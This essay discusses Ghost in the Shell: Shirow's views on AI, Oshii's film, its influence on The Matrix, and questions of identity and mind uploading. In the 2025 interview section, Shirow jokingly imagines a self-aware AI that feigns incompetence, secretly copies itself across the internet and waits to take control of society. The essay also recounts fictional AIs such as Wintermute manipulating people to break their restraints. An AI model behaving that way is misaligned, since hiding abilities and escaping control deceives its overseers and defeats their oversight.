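# Ghost in the Shell and how people imagine AI

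## Masamune Shirow's story and his own views on AI

*Ghost in the Shell* is a Japanese science-fiction series about a police unit in a near future where many people have computer implants in their brains. It began as a manga, or comic, by the artist Masamune Shirow, which ran in a magazine of the Tokyo publisher Kodansha from May 1989 until late 1990. The heroine, Major Motoko Kusanagi, is a cyborg with a human brain and an otherwise artificial body. She hunts a hacker called the Puppet Master, who turns out to be a government program that claims to be alive, and the two eventually merge.

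Shirow is the pen name of Masanori Oda, born in Kobe in 1961. He started out in fan magazines, according to SF Encyclopedia's *Shirow Masamune*, and his comic *Appleseed* had won the Seiun Award, a Japanese science-fiction prize, before he began *Ghost in the Shell*. He keeps his face out of the press and seldom gives interviews.

Mamoru Oshii's 1995 animated film made the story famous, and he followed it with *Innocence* in 2004. Kenji Kamiyama's television series *Stand Alone Complex* started in 2002, and a live-action Hollywood film with Scarlett Johansson came out in 2017. The newest version is a 2026 series from the studio Science SARU, whose director goes by the name Mokochan. Colbert (2026), in *‘The Ghost in the Shell’ Director, Character Designer on Keeping Motoko True*, reported its arrival on Prime Video in July. Wescott (2026), in *Roundtable Interview*, calls it the first strictly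 faithful animation of the manga, since earlier directors had borrowed characters, images and plot points to make their own versions.

### The terms and the title

A few invented words recur in every version. A ghost is the mind or self that makes someone a person, whatever their body is made of, and a shell is the body, natural or manufactured, that a ghost inhabits. A cyberbrain is a brain with implants that connect it directly to computer networks. Ghost-hacking means breaking into a cyberbrain through that connection to control a person or plant false memories. Ghost-dubbing means copying a ghost from a living person into a machine. *The Ghost Outside Its Shell* (Komel, 2016), a philosophical reading of the series, explains that in the manga ghost-dubbing is nearly impossible and the copy is always worse than the original.

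The history of the title begins before the story. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), the Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle used the phrase "the ghost in the machine" to ridicule René Descartes's doctrine that mind and body are separate. The novelist and essayist Arthur Koestler used the phrase as the title of a 1967 book. He agreed with Ryle that no independent, immaterial mind inside the body controls it, but he also thought the behaviourist psychologists of his day were wrong to treat people as mere machines. He instead proposed a hierarchy of "holons", units that are each both a whole and a part of something larger, such as a cell in an organ.

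Shirow took both a phrase and the idea of holons from Koestler. Suvilay (2017), in *L'âme des machines dans The Ghost in the Shell*, argues that he wanted to popularise the idea and extend it to computers. She considers the attempt a partial failure because the comic form changed the message and each later adapter built a separate, incompatible world. Shirow wanted the English title from the start. Komel reports that his editor preferred a title with more action, so the manga is called *Kōkaku Kidōtai* in Japan, roughly "Mobile Armored Riot Police".

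So the word "ghost" reached Shirow from two writers who denied that there was any ghost that could leave the machine. *Shirow Masamune and the Predictions of “Ghost in the Shell”*, a 2025 essay on Nippon.com, attributes the same denial to Shirow, who on this reading treats brain, body and surroundings as one network. That view fits poorly with a plot in which a program enters a body and leaves it again.

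### The plot, and what Oshii did to it

The story opens in 2029. Kusanagi leads the field team of Public Security Section 9, a government unit that fights cybercrime. The Puppet Master is a criminal who works through the ghost-hacked bodies of other people. Section 9 captures a factory-made body and finds the Puppet Master inside it. The supposed hacker is Project 2501, a program that became self-aware and escaped its makers in Section 6, an arm of the foreign ministry. It asks for political asylum as a sentient being. After the body is destroyed, Section 9 considers the matter closed, until Kusanagi discovers the Puppet Master in her own cyberbrain. It can copy itself, but every copy would have the same flaws, so it wants to reproduce as organisms do, by joining with someone different. Kusanagi agrees to merge with it.

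The Puppet Master plot fills less of the manga than viewers of the film may expect. Ruh (2017), in *Who Is The Real Motoko Kusanagi?*, points out that the Puppet Master first appears in chapter 9, more than halfway through, and doesn't return until the end, when the merger serves as a deus ex machina that frees Kusanagi from her job. The rest is episodic. Section 9 raids an orphan relief centre that may be brainwashing people, investigates robots that attack their owners and explores an old Soviet submarine base. A couple of short chapters focus on the Fuchikoma, the unit's naive AI tanks, which provide comic relief and also argue about what counts as life.

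Oshii and his scriptwriter, Kazunori Itō, built the film around the Puppet Master. They had officials discuss it in the opening scene and made it responsible for hacking a minister's interpreter, which is an unrelated crime in the manga. They cut the Fuchikoma, the cartoonish faces and most of the international politics. Kusanagi, who parties, jokes and has love affairs in the manga, is severe and introspective in the film. Schodt, one of the manga's English translators, judged the film "more Oshii's than Shirow's" in *Masamune Shirow*, his write-up of a 1998 interview with the artist. Oshii told Asahara, who interviewed him for the series' official website, that he generally had no input from Shirow on either of his films.

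The film adaptation also left out the notes that Shirow wrote in the white space between his panels. They explain what characters are doing, name his sources, speculate about the soul, and give technical details such as how often a Fuchikoma needs new fluid for its neurochips (every two months). One note concerns the merger, when Kusanagi sees the Puppet Master as an angel. In it, Shirow suggests that the angel may be a figment of her imagination, according to Nikkei Asia's 2025 email interview, *AI will not change humans, says “Ghost in the Shell” creator*. Without the note, it is easy to take the scene as the birth of a new species.

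### What Shirow was reading and what he was after

In 2023 Kodansha's editors questioned Shirow at length about the manga, which they said no one had done before. In Young Magazine's *Original author Shirow Masamune talks about “Ghost in the Shell” #01*, he began with the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway devised in 1970. It uses a grid of cells, each alive or dead. A live cell survives to the next step only if it has two or three live neighbours, and a dead cell comes alive only if it has exactly three. Although these rules don't specify any shapes, they produce ones that blink, crawl across the grid or give off other moving shapes.

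Shirow called the Game of Life a sort of "automated art generator" and said it inspired the framework for the fictional universe he built in the 1980s. In that universe, *Appleseed* takes place about a century after *Ghost in the Shell*. He returned to the game at the end of the interview, in Young Magazine's *Original author Shirow Masamune talks about “Ghost in the Shell” #03* (2023). He said most popular fiction works with tragedy and emotion, while he had aimed for the sense of wonder "encompassed within probability and logic". If the manga had a theme, he said, it was the answer the Game of Life would produce to the question of what will become of humanity. He also sees the films and series as answers that grew out of the manga and were never meant to retrace it.

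Shirow ties the game to his universe as a whole and does not mention the Puppet Master in this connection, although a link to that character, a program that develops aims its makers never designed, is plausible. He comes closer to this idea when he talks about the Fuchikoma. In Young Magazine's *Original author Shirow Masamune talks about “Ghost in the Shell” #02* (2023), he described a method he credits to the manga artist Tetsuya Chiba, in which the author gives characters a personality and some autonomy and then follows where they go. The Fuchikoma, which he said "sort of move on their own", are the only characters he has ever handled this way.

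Douglas Hofstadter's *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) is another likely source, though the evidence for it is thinner. The book is about how a system of meaningless symbols can come to refer to itself, and how a self might arise from that, so it would suit the Puppet Master well. Nikkei Asia reports that a 2025 exhibition on Shirow in Tokyo included the book among his influences, but Shirow doesn't mention it in the Schodt and Kodansha interviews.

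Shirow says he has bought *Nikkei Science* since 1974, when he was twelve or thirteen, except when he couldn't afford it. The Nippon.com essay calls the manga "shockingly prophetic" about the internet age and attributes this to such reading. Shirow gives engineers most of the credit. He says they decided that the world ought to develop in some direction and worked hard to get it there, and that he read about their work and thought he could use it in a story.

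Schodt asked Shirow whether he was trying to fuse science with spirituality. Shirow said he had no such plan, but that the religious approach in his work was "probably closest to animism", meaning gods in the sense of nature, with no all-powerful deity in charge. In his example, people who see a dragon rise from a pond and bring rain are describing the same event as people who see water evaporate and fall again. He added that most people now treat computers as magic, because they know what goes in and what comes out but not what happens in between.

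### The interviews of 1998 and 2023

Schodt met Shirow in a hotel lobby in Kobe on 28 January 1998 and was surprised to learn that Shirow, whose manga imagined a networked future, did not use the internet. They talked mostly about robots and society, and little about AI itself. Shirow was relaxed about technology, which he said was "ultimately only a problem in the way it's used by people". He thought ordinary Japanese would accept micromachines or genetic engineering fairly quickly. He expected the trouble to come from the law, which he called ridiculously slow, since Japan had only just begun to allow organ transplants after years of argument. He also worried about the gap between rich and poor, and wanted a more compassionate capitalism to accompany the new machines.

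His remarks on robots were more playful. Schodt asked whether robots would one day live in Japan as full members of society. Shirow thought it would be great fun but did not expect to see it. He laughed and suggested that a machine able to live with humans as an equal might not be a robot: "Perhaps it's just a human made of different materials." He then turned to what would happen when a humanoid robot tripped and hurt a child ("Imagine the lawsuits"). He also compared living things to robots. Jumping spiders, which he used to watch for long stretches, might be thinking, he said, but they were also close to robots with a goal programmed into them. And if chemistry explains emotions, he asked, "what are we?"

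In the Kodansha interview twenty-five years later, Shirow gave his plainest account of what happens in the manga. He said it was the story of people who take on new functions through implants in the head, up to the first person to have a working AI running on her own nervous system. More exactly, the AI accompanies her on a network of micromachines that runs on the nerves of her spine. Komel describes the Puppet Master's request as an uncanny marriage proposal, but Shirow's account sounds more like an installation. The sequel, *Man-Machine Interface*, was about what follows when such people multiply and start to compete with one another. He now thinks he should have given it different characters and a different title.

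Shirow was looking back over thirty years, and he opened his answer by saying that people can do similar things with smartphones now, so he may remember the story as neater than it was. But the note about the angel is in the manga itself, which means he was already offering readers a non-mystical reading of the scene long before anyone owned a smartphone. He also admitted that he had "failed a bit" in showing the relation between brain and micromachines clearly in pictures. If so, readers who saw a mystical union were responding to what he drew.

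Shirow has not finished the Puppet Master's story either. The first half, until the Puppet Master begins to want to merge with Kusanagi, is coming out in another manga series, *Pandora in the Crimson Shell*. The second half, titled *Glitch Witch*, was dormant in 2023.

### The interview of 2025

Shirow made his fullest comments on real AI in emails to Nikkei Asia when he was 63. He wrote that the merger of Kusanagi and the Puppet Master is an "advanced functional enhancement" of a human being through AI, and can be seen as the same thing as people using smartphones all the time. He does not own a smartphone or use social media himself. Railways and aeroplanes extended people's reach and telephones let them talk across the world, he argued, without making anyone less human. He then supposed that "human" covers every hominin back to *Ardipithecus*, some six million years ago, and asked whether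 the word would still apply after further changes as large as those between *Ardipithecus* and us.

Shirow sees AI as one more step in a long series. He thinks humanity faces problems that are hard to solve without AI and has "already stepped onto an irreversible path", whether or not it is ready. In his view, whether the enhancement turns out well depends on what individuals decide and do. He did not sound hopeful about their judgment, because he thinks people live in a narrow world of perception made up largely of mistakes and delusions, and that better technology does not get them out of it.

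In 2025, Shirow was sceptical about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the full range of human abilities. He thought such systems would first have to learn to recognise their own errors, and that society would need rules for them. His main worry was whether, if they do arrive, a society that relies on computers for its decisions could still uphold basic values "fairly and justly" when religious, ideological and political interests influence how the systems are built. He wondered what an AI would reply if asked whether abortion is ethically legitimate, or whether a country's claim to some territory is valid. He argued that the answer would reflect the values of the AI's developers, and behind them those of their companies, cultures and nations.

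In the same interview he predicted that general AI will evolve regardless of "the intentions of its engineers". I think the contradiction here is only apparent, because an engineer can pass on the assumptions of a company or a country without intending to, and may be unable to stop it. He wrote that human beings themselves are "more frightening than AI".

When asked whether an AI could have a ghost, Shirow answered with what Nikkei Asia presents as a joke. He suggested that a self-aware AI might "feign incompetence". It would improve itself in secret, copy its code across the internet, and wait while people went on upgrading its abilities, its power supply and the automation around it. It would stay hidden until it could reproduce without human help, and then it could take control of society. He added that even this might be better than an AI that quietly gave up on humanity and killed itself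 in despair.

### Whether the views fit together

Shirow seems to hold two opinions, since he groups AI with the railway but also imagines an AI that lies in wait for its makers. Both are in the 2025 interview, so a change of mind over the years cannot explain the difference. His joking tone partly explains it, as does the "if" he attaches to the hiding machine. The railway comparison is about AI as people use it now, while the hiding machine belongs to a future he doubts.

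His aside to Schodt in 1998 may do more to connect them. If a robot that can live with humans as an equal is really a human made of different materials, then an AI with a ghost is a person rather than a tool, and people are what frightens Shirow. The hidden AI behaves like a clever prisoner, and it depends on humans to the end for power and machinery. Shirow has not made this connection himself, and the remarks are twenty-seven years apart, but they are at least compatible.

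Other things he has said hold up less well. His view that technology is a problem only in how people use it doesn't account for the feigning AI, because nobody is using that AI. He also told Schodt that a virtual world contains nothing totally unpredictable, since someone has to program it. He was explaining why foreign travel was still worth the trouble, so it would be unfair to treat the remark as a theory of software. Still, the Puppet Master surprises the people who programmed it, and any interesting run of the Game of Life does the same in a small way.

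The smartphone comparison is the weakest of these. It fits Kusanagi, who gains new abilities from the merger, though she may no longer be Kusanagi afterward. But it leaves out the Puppet Master, which proposes the merger in the manga. Unlike a phone, the Puppet Master has its own reasons for merging, including a fear of dying out.

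## What The Matrix and later fiction took from it

Western audiences mostly met *Ghost in the Shell* on videotape. Oshii's film opened in Japan in November 1995, in Britain a month later and in the United States on 29 March 1996. Schodt reports that Manga Entertainment, a company based in London and Chicago, paid part of the film's cost, and that Oshii directed it with a foreign audience in mind.

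The film did poorly in cinemas. Its worldwide gross is usually given as $10 million, and its budget was 330 million yen, or about $3 million. If these figures are correct, some accounts are wrong to say that the gross did not cover the budget. The film may still have lost money in cinemas, since theatres keep a large share of ticket sales and distributors pay for prints and advertising.

The American videotape came out on 18 June 1996, and in August it became the first Japanese film to top *Billboard* magazine's US video sales chart. Schodt dates this to August 1995, which must be a slip, because the film had not yet opened anywhere. He reports sales of over a quarter of a million copies by the end of 1997. By 2002 worldwide sales had passed 1.6 million, including more than a million in the United States but only a little over 100,000 in Japan. By contrast, the English edition of the manga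 had shipped nearly 30,000 copies when Schodt wrote. So an American film-maker of the late 1990s who mentions *Ghost in the Shell* probably means Oshii's severe film, which lacks the jokes and marginal notes of Shirow's manga.

### The pitch to Joel Silver

*The Matrix* (1999), written and directed by the sisters Lana and Lilly Wachowski, is about a hacker named Neo who learns that his world is a simulation. Its producer, Joel Silver, told the best-known story about its origins in DVD features for *The Matrix* and *The Animatrix*, a 2003 collection of animated shorts set in the same world. Bold Entrance's *Source Code* quotes Silver as saying that "they showed me this animated Japanese cartoon" and that they wanted to do that "for real". He doesn't name the cartoon in that sentence, and Bold Entrance says only that it was "most likely" *Ghost in the Shell*.

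Some evidence supports the identification. Mitsuhisa Ishikawa of Production I.G, the studio that animated Oshii's film, told the British television programme *The South Bank Show* in 2006 that the Wachowskis had used it as a "promotional tool". He thought a film like *The Matrix* would have been very hard to explain to a studio in writing. But Ishikawa had an obvious stake in the story, and he was guessing at the Wachowskis' reasons.

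The Wachowskis' own statement is firmer. Looper's *The Three Classic Anime Movies That Inspired The Matrix* reports that they named *Ghost in the Shell*, *Akira* and *Ninja Scroll* in a chat on the Warner site. They said they had tried to bring "a juxtaposition of time and space in action beats" over from anime. Widescreen Review's *The Matrix DVD Masters Chat* (1999) announced an online event for 6 November 1999, in which DVD owners would watch the film at the same time and question the directors, and Warner Home Video (2000) confirmed that it took place that month. When someone asked about the odds of their directing a straight live-action version of an anime, the Wachowskis answered, "I thought we did", according to the extracts in Fresh Catch's *Q&A Reloaded* (2003).

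The Wachowskis also denied some suggested influences. They said online that they had never seen *Megazone 23*, an earlier anime about a simulated city, and that they enjoyed Grant Morrison's comic *The Invisibles* but had not used it. These denials make it more believable that the three titles they named were influences.

But the statement concerns only the staging of action, and it credits three films. One of them, *Ninja Scroll*, is a swordsman's adventure with no computers in it, yet its link to *The Matrix* is at least as well documented as that of *Ghost in the Shell*. Mike Arias, who produced *The Animatrix*, described it as a film the Wachowskis "talk about all the time" in Matrix Fans' *Interview with Mike Arias (Producer) from The Animatrix (2003)*. In another interview preserved by Matrix Fans, an interviewer for the official *Matrix* website told the film's director, Yoshiaki Kawajiri,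 that it had been recommended to the cast.

Retellings have exaggerated how much *The Matrix* took from *Ghost in the Shell*. Outlaw Vern's 2021 review of *The Animatrix* mocks retellings that call the film almost a scene-for-scene remake, so close that the Wachowskis had to ask permission. Vern notes that a popular video of the matching images is 76 seconds long. Far Out's *How ‘The Matrix’ was inspired by the greatest anime movies* still calls the film "something of a remake".

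The dates leave hardly any time for the events in another version of the story. Asher-Perrin (2016), in *A Myth About Truth, Reality, and Self-Actualization*, repeats an account in which the Wachowskis showed Silver the anime and he told them to direct something else first, which became *Bound*. But *Bound* came out in 1996, the same year the anime reached America. Even in that account, the sisters already had a script when they showed Silver the anime. Warner Bros. had signed a deal that included *The Matrix* in 1994, a year before Oshii's film opened. The project did not start with the anime, though the anime may have shaped later drafts and did help a producer picture the result.

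### The borrowings one by one

The makers of *The Matrix* have confirmed only a general debt to the way anime stretches and cuts time in a fight. SF Encyclopedia's *Matrix, The* agrees, and calls Oshii's film a "particular influence" on the attempt to turn cyberpunk, the branch of science fiction about hackers and computer networks, into martial-arts action. The effects supervisor John Gaeta credited different influences for the most famous effect in *The Matrix*, "bullet time", in which the camera seems to circle a person in extreme slow motion. He named Katsuhiro Otomo, the director of *Akira*, and the music videos of Michel Gondry.

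Critics infer that *The Matrix* took its green code from *Ghost in the Shell*, and the inference is a strong one. The titles in Oshii's film form out of shifting green digits, which his computer-graphics director made by converting staff names into code and then into numbers. *The Matrix* opens with green characters running down a black screen. Simon Whiteley, who designed those characters, credited his Japanese wife and said he liked to tell people that the code was made of sushi recipes. That explains the shapes of the characters, which include reversed Japanese script, but not the idea of opening a film this way. Old computer monitors often glowed green and could have suggested the colour to both films.

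Critics have also inferred a link because people in both films connect to a network through sockets at the back of the neck, a placement specific enough to suggest influence. But the sockets mean different things in the two films. Kusanagi and her colleagues plug themselves in as part of their work, at the risk of ghost-hacking. In *The Matrix* the machines install the sockets, and Neo discovers his when he wakes up in a pod.

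The shoot-out among the pillars has the least evidence of being borrowed. Near the end of Oshii's film, Kusanagi shelters behind stone columns while a tank's guns tear them apart. Neo and Trinity fight their way through a lobby whose pillars burst in much the same way. But neither Wachowski seems to have confirmed the connection, and the idea could also have come from the Hong Kong director John Woo, whose gunfights routinely destroy the room. BFI's *The Matrix* lists him among the people the Wachowskis borrowed from. The action is different too, since Kusanagi is alone, outgunned and about to lose her limbs, while Neo and Trinity win easily.

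### Two ideas of AI

In *The Matrix*, intelligent machines have defeated humanity and farm people for energy. They keep their captives quiet with a shared simulation of 1999, patrolled by programs called agents. The heroes fight to get people out. The Puppet Master in *Ghost in the Shell* also deceives people, but it doesn't rule anyone. It asks a government for asylum and then asks Kusanagi to merge with it. Neo's freedom begins when he is unplugged from the simulation, whereas Kusanagi ends her film more connected than she has ever been.

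In Oshii's film, a rubbish collector remembers a wife and child he never had, because a hacker planted the memories in his mind. Everyone inside the Matrix is in roughly his position, and this is the closest the two films come to sharing an idea. If the Wachowskis took a theme from Oshii as well as a style, this is the most likely one, but the novelist Philip K. Dick was writing about false memories and fake worlds long before either film.

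Arias told the Los Angeles Times, in *Inspired by the film they inspired*, that American cinema absorbs things and spits them out in "a processed, diluted form". This is close to the view that Hollywood kept the film's look without its ideas, but Arias was speaking generally, out of worry about the future of anime, and did not single out *The Matrix*.

The charge is largely fair for the first film, with one exception. Agent Smith, the chief of the programs hunting Neo, confesses to a prisoner that he hates the simulation and needs to get out of it, a wish that has nothing to do with his duties. In the sequels he breaks free and copies himself over everyone he meets. Other programs hide to avoid deletion, and two of them smuggle out a daughter they love. Neo ends the war by making a bargain with the machines.

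"The Second Renaissance", a two-part short in *The Animatrix* about how the war began, tells the machines' side of the story most fully. ACMI, an Australian museum of film and screen culture, describes robots that wanted "autonomy and freedom" before they rose against their owners. One of them stands trial for killing an owner who meant to scrap it. Later the machines found their own state and ask to join the United Nations, but the humans refuse. This is much closer to the Puppet Master's request for asylum than anything in the 1999 film. The Wachowskis said in the 1999 extracts that they had already written this history in some detail and hoped to tell it in an anime series.

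The Wachowskis kept the idea of AI but left most of it out of the first film. It is unclear whether any of it came from *Ghost in the Shell*. Artificial workers who revolt go back at least to Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which introduced the word "robot". BFI reports that the Wachowskis had Keanu Reeves, who plays Neo, read Kevin Kelly's *Out of Control* before he opened the script. Kelly's book is non-fiction about self-organising systems and machines that come to behave like living things. Shirow was fascinated by the Game of Life, which belongs to the same field, so he and the Wachowskis may have reached similar ideas through separate reading.

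The Matrix trilogy does not include the merger of human and program as Shirow and Oshii present it. The two do unite in the last film, when Smith overwrites Neo, but this is an attack, and it destroys them both.

### What was there before Shirow

William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer* (1984) came out five years before the manga began. In the novel, an AI called Wintermute manipulates a group of people, including a washed-up hacker named Case, into breaking the restraints its makers built into it. Wintermute wants to join with a second AI, Neuromancer, and become something greater than either. The two merge, and the combined being spreads through the whole network.

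Much of the Puppet Master is already in Neuromancer, where a program works through people, outgrows its purpose and seeks completion in another mind. A Japanese translation appeared in 1986, so Shirow could have read it, though that doesn't prove he did. The critic Jack Nicholls questions the originality of Oshii's film because he sees a debt to Gibson in it. But Gibson's plot has no human partner for the AI, since Wintermute uses Case without wanting to become him. Wintermute also doesn't ask for legal protection or argue that a living thing must be able to reproduce and die. These parts of the Puppet Master's story are better candidates for Shirow's own contribution.

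*The Matrix* took its title from Gibson, whose hackers enter a "matrix" of the world's data. They connect through electrodes on the head, and some characters have sockets behind the ear, so the idea of plugging in a brain was old by 1995. Gibson did not mind the borrowing, and called the film "arguably the ultimate 'cyberpunk' artifact". He said its makers had absorbed earlier work as he had always done, and he thought the film was closer to Dick than to *Neuromancer*.

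In *Blade Runner* (1982), Ridley Scott's film of a Philip K. Dick novel, an artificial person called a replicant learns that her childhood memories belong to somebody else. When a fan asked the Wachowskis whether the film had influenced them, they answered, "Of course there's influence," according to Fresh Catch. Probst wrote in *American Cinematographer* in April 1999 that the pair had grown up on comic books, Japanese animation and films of all kinds.

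With so many possible sources, a broad shared theme is poor evidence of a debt to *Ghost in the Shell*. Doubtful memories, wired brains and scheming AIs were already common in fiction. A particular image, such as the green titles or a socket in the nape of the neck, is better evidence because fewer earlier works have it. This favours the view that the Wachowskis took mainly images from Oshii, but the method is limited because borrowed ideas are harder to trace than borrowed images.

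### James Cameron and later works

The director James Cameron called Oshii's film "a stunning work of speculative fiction" and the first truly adult animated film to reach such literary and visual excellence. He didn't say here that he took anything from it, though people often cite his praise as evidence of influence. Critics have also pointed to his *Avatar* (2009), in which a disabled soldier operates a second body with his mind, but other stories had put minds into new bodies before.

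*The Animatrix* is more clearly connected to anime, though not to Oshii in particular. The Wachowskis hired Kawajiri to direct one segment and write another, and he was pleased that younger directors had built on the style of his *Ninja Scroll*. Arias said that all the Japanese directors on the project loved *The Matrix*. By then the exchange between American film and anime went both ways, and he noted that American investors had invested heavily in *Innocence*, Oshii's sequel to *Ghost in the Shell*.

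The Japanese figure skater Yuzuru Hanyu, a two-time Olympic champion, borrowed directly from the 1995 film in *Echoes of Life*, his science-fiction ice show about what life means. He skates in it to "Utai IV: Reawakening", from Kenji Kawai's score for the film.

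## Kusanagi and the question of whether a mind can leave its body

The rubbish collector in Oshii's 1995 film thinks his wife wants a divorce. Hoping to save his marriage, he stops along his route to hack into what he thinks is her cyberbrain and find out why, but he is helping the Puppet Master attack the minister's interpreter. After his arrest, Section 9 tells him that he has no wife or child and lives alone. The photograph he showed a workmate, saying it was of his daughter, has no girl in it.

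### Memory as evidence

The man cannot tell that his marriage is false, because it feels to him like the rest of his past. The police can correct him only because they have checked how he actually lives. So in a world where hackers can write to a brain, a sincere memory is weak evidence of what happened. But he is still the same lonely man after the hack, with false beliefs about his life and real grief over them. His marriage never happened to anyone, unlike the replicant's memories in *Blade Runner*, which came from another person.

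Batou, Kusanagi's closest colleague, says of the case that all data are both reality and fantasy, and that what a person collects in a lifetime is a tiny part of the whole. Lozano-Méndez (2015), in *Mamoru Oshii's Exploration of the Potentialities of Consciousness*, takes him to mean that people needn't obsess over whether their memories are reliable as long as they remain sentient and keep a sense of self. This advice is sensible for Batou but doesn't help someone whose sense of self was built around a daughter.

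The case makes Kusanagi doubt whether she was ever human. In a lift at Section 9's headquarters, she tells Batou that the Puppet Master's factory-made body looks like her. She says the real Kusanagi may have died long ago and been replaced by her, a replica with a computer for a brain, or may never have existed. Batou answers that she has real brain tissue in her skull and that people treat her as a person. She replies that nobody has ever seen their own brain, and that she can only infer her existence from her surroundings.

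Nobody in our world has seen their own brain either, but few people worry about it because, unlike Kusanagi, they have no reason to suspect that someone has swapped it. She could ask a surgeon to look, but she would have to trust the surgeon and her own artificial eyes. She then asks what would follow if a computer brain could produce a ghost by itself. Even if she were certain she had a ghost, that would then not show that she had ever been human.

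Her doubt therefore differs from the one Descartes thought he had defeated. He argued that he could not doubt his own existence, since doubting is thinking and something must be doing it. As Lozano-Méndez points out, Kusanagi can conclude from this that some consciousness exists, but not what kind it is or whether it has the history it seems to have.

The audience sees something Kusanagi doesn't. The opening titles show technicians enclosing a brain in a manufactured body, so she is probably wrong to fear that she has no brain. But *Sex and the Single Cyborg* (Orbaugh, 2002) observes that we can't tell whether this is the first time or the thousandth. The titles also don't show whose memories the brain holds. The rubbish collector has a human brain and false memories, and the same could be true of Kusanagi.

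### One survivor or none

The Puppet Master tells Kusanagi that if they merge, both will be slightly changed "but neither will lose anything", and that afterwards no one will be able to tell them apart. Whether she would survive the merger is a version of a problem that the British philosopher Derek Parfit discussed in a 1971 paper and in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He imagined two people fusing into one person, who would seem to remember both lives and have some of the character of each. Parfit wrote before the film was made, so the application to Kusanagi below is not his.

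If Kusanagi and the Puppet Master are each the same individual as the new being, they must also be the same individual as each other. They plainly were not, since Kusanagi spent most of the film hunting the Puppet Master. At most one of them can be identical to the new being, and if they contributed equally to it, there is no good reason to pick one over the other.

Fusion would then seem to kill both. Parfit thought this was the wrong thing to worry about. He held that what matters in survival is psychological connectedness, which consists of direct links such as memories, intentions and traits of character, and the continuity formed by overlapping chains of these links. Unlike identity, connectedness comes in degrees, and N can have a good deal of it with both K and P. Once we know how much, Parfit would say, there is no further fact about whether N is "really" Kusanagi.

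*Innocence* gives some idea of how much of Kusanagi and the Puppet Master survives their merger. The merged being remembers Batou and comes to his aid when he is in danger. When he lends her his vest, as he once lent her his jacket, she remarks that he hasn't changed. The Puppet Master's side is harder to see, though Lozano-Méndez finds it in her long view of events and her covert way of intervening in them. By Parfit's standard, Kusanagi seems to keep most of what matters in survival.

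Kusanagi loses something when she merges with the Puppet Master, despite what it promised. Parfit noted that when two people fuse, traits that conflict may weaken or cancel each other. Kusanagi doubted her own reality, while the Puppet Master never doubted that it existed. When Batou asks in *Innocence* whether she is happy, she answers that she is at least free from inner conflict. Most people would give up their doubt for that freedom, but doubt was a large part of who Kusanagi was in the first film.

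The question is simpler for someone who thinks a person goes wherever her brain goes. Section 6's snipers destroy Kusanagi's body just after the merger, but her brain case survives and Batou puts it into a black-market shell. On this view she is still Kusanagi, with a program added, which is close to Shirow's comparison of the merger with smartphones. The Puppet Master then gains little from the merger, although it did want to be able to die. The new being herself disagrees with this view, telling Batou that she is neither the woman known as the Major nor the program known as the Puppet Master.

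Scholars disagree about who is left after the merger. Silvio (1999), in *Refiguring the Radical Cyborg in Mamoru Oshii's Ghost in the Shell*, writes that the "parents" cease to exist, and also that they are and are not the child. In Orbaugh's reading, Kusanagi becomes both herself and her own offspring. Lozano-Méndez says that the parents disappear, yet he still calls the being in *Innocence* Motoko and discusses her feelings for Batou. If Parfit is right, these accounts are less muddled than they look, because each describes a real part of what happened and no deeper fact makes one of them correct.

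All of this assumes the film's premise. Lozano-Méndez doubts that a mind spread over a network could fit into one electronic brain, and finds it even less plausible that the merger takes a fraction of a second and that the merged mind ends up in an organic one. Parfit only needed to suppose that fusion happened, but someone who hoped to carry it out would have to explain how.

### Ghost-dubbing and mind uploading

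In the 1995 film, Kusanagi's mind never clearly leaves her brain. When she changes shells, her brain is moved to the new one. Mind uploading would move or copy the mind without the brain, and the film comes closest to it with the Puppet Master, which was never in a brain.

Ghost-dubbing hardly matters to that film's plot. The Puppet Master dismisses the idea of copying itself ("a copy is merely a copy"), but it means a program duplicating itself, which does not harm the program. Ghost-dubbing starts with a living person, and in *Innocence* it is a crime with victims. The company Locus Solus sells female robots that have begun killing their owners. Batou finds that the company has been copying the ghosts of trafficked girls into the robots to make them more lifelike, and that an employee altered the robots so that the killings would bring the police.

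Each copy harms the girl whose ghost is used. Lozano-Méndez describes the original ghost as a template that deteriorates with every use until it is beyond recovery. This injury, along with the flaws in the copy that Komel describes, makes dubbing a much darker idea than a poor recording.

Proposals for uploading raise the same questions of moving, copying and harm, but they combine them differently. If a machine scans a brain and leaves it unharmed, the person is still there afterwards, and the upload is a second individual even if it remembers being the first. If the scan destroys the brain, only the upload remains, and people are more tempted to say that the mind has moved. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's 2008 roadmap for "whole brain emulation" considered a scan of this kind, in which a machine would slice a preserved brain and image the slices. The computer running the upload would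 do exactly the same thing whether or not the scan destroyed the brain. The original's survival matters greatly to the original but doesn't change the copy, so it is an odd basis for deciding whether the copy is the same person.

Ghost-dubbing fits neither case, because it leaves the girls alive but each copy damages them further. A destructive scan does its harm once, and anyone can then duplicate the file without further loss, whereas a ghost wears out with copying, like a master tape. Oshii's ghosts therefore do not behave like pure information, and a viewer who takes the films as an advertisement for uploading has to overlook this.

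Shirow was more relaxed about a mind leaving its body. In his *Man-Machine Interface*, Kusanagi operates several robot bodies around the world at once, and constant synchronisation keeps them a single mind. In Oshii's *Innocence*, she loads only a fraction of herself into one of the company's robots, as a last resort. Lozano-Méndez considers Oshii less naive than Shirow because Oshii's Kusanagi cannot make such a change and then carry on with her old colleagues as if nothing had happened.

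Writers on uploading who make real use of the series are hard to find. In *Human Ghosts and Hybrid Machines*, a student paper from Dublin, McVey (2014) argues that the film shows the advantages of leaving the material body altogether, a stronger claim than the plot supports. *Beyond Ghost in the (Human) Shell* (Corbett, 2009), published in the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, is mainly about the cyborg. Lozano-Méndez comes closest, because he compares the films with the views of organised transhumanists, who favour using technology to extend human abilities. He cites a 2005 survey of the World Transhumanist Association in which 95 per cent of 586 respondents said people had a right to do this, but only 46 per cent thought humans and posthumans could share one society.

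He complains that transhumanists have paid too little attention to who would fund the research and own the results, a subject cyberpunk had covered since *Neuromancer*. Kusanagi, for example, may resign from Section 9, but she would have to return her body and the memories it holds, so whether her mind can leave its body depends partly on employment law.

### What kind of freedom she gets

Much of the academic debate about Kusanagi concerns power and sex, and draws on a 1985 essay by the American scholar Donna Haraway, usually known as "A Cyborg Manifesto". Haraway used the cyborg as an image of people with no pure or natural origin, whose mixed make-up could blur the lines between human and animal, organism and machine, and male and female. She also warned that the technology behind the cyborg could tighten control over such people.

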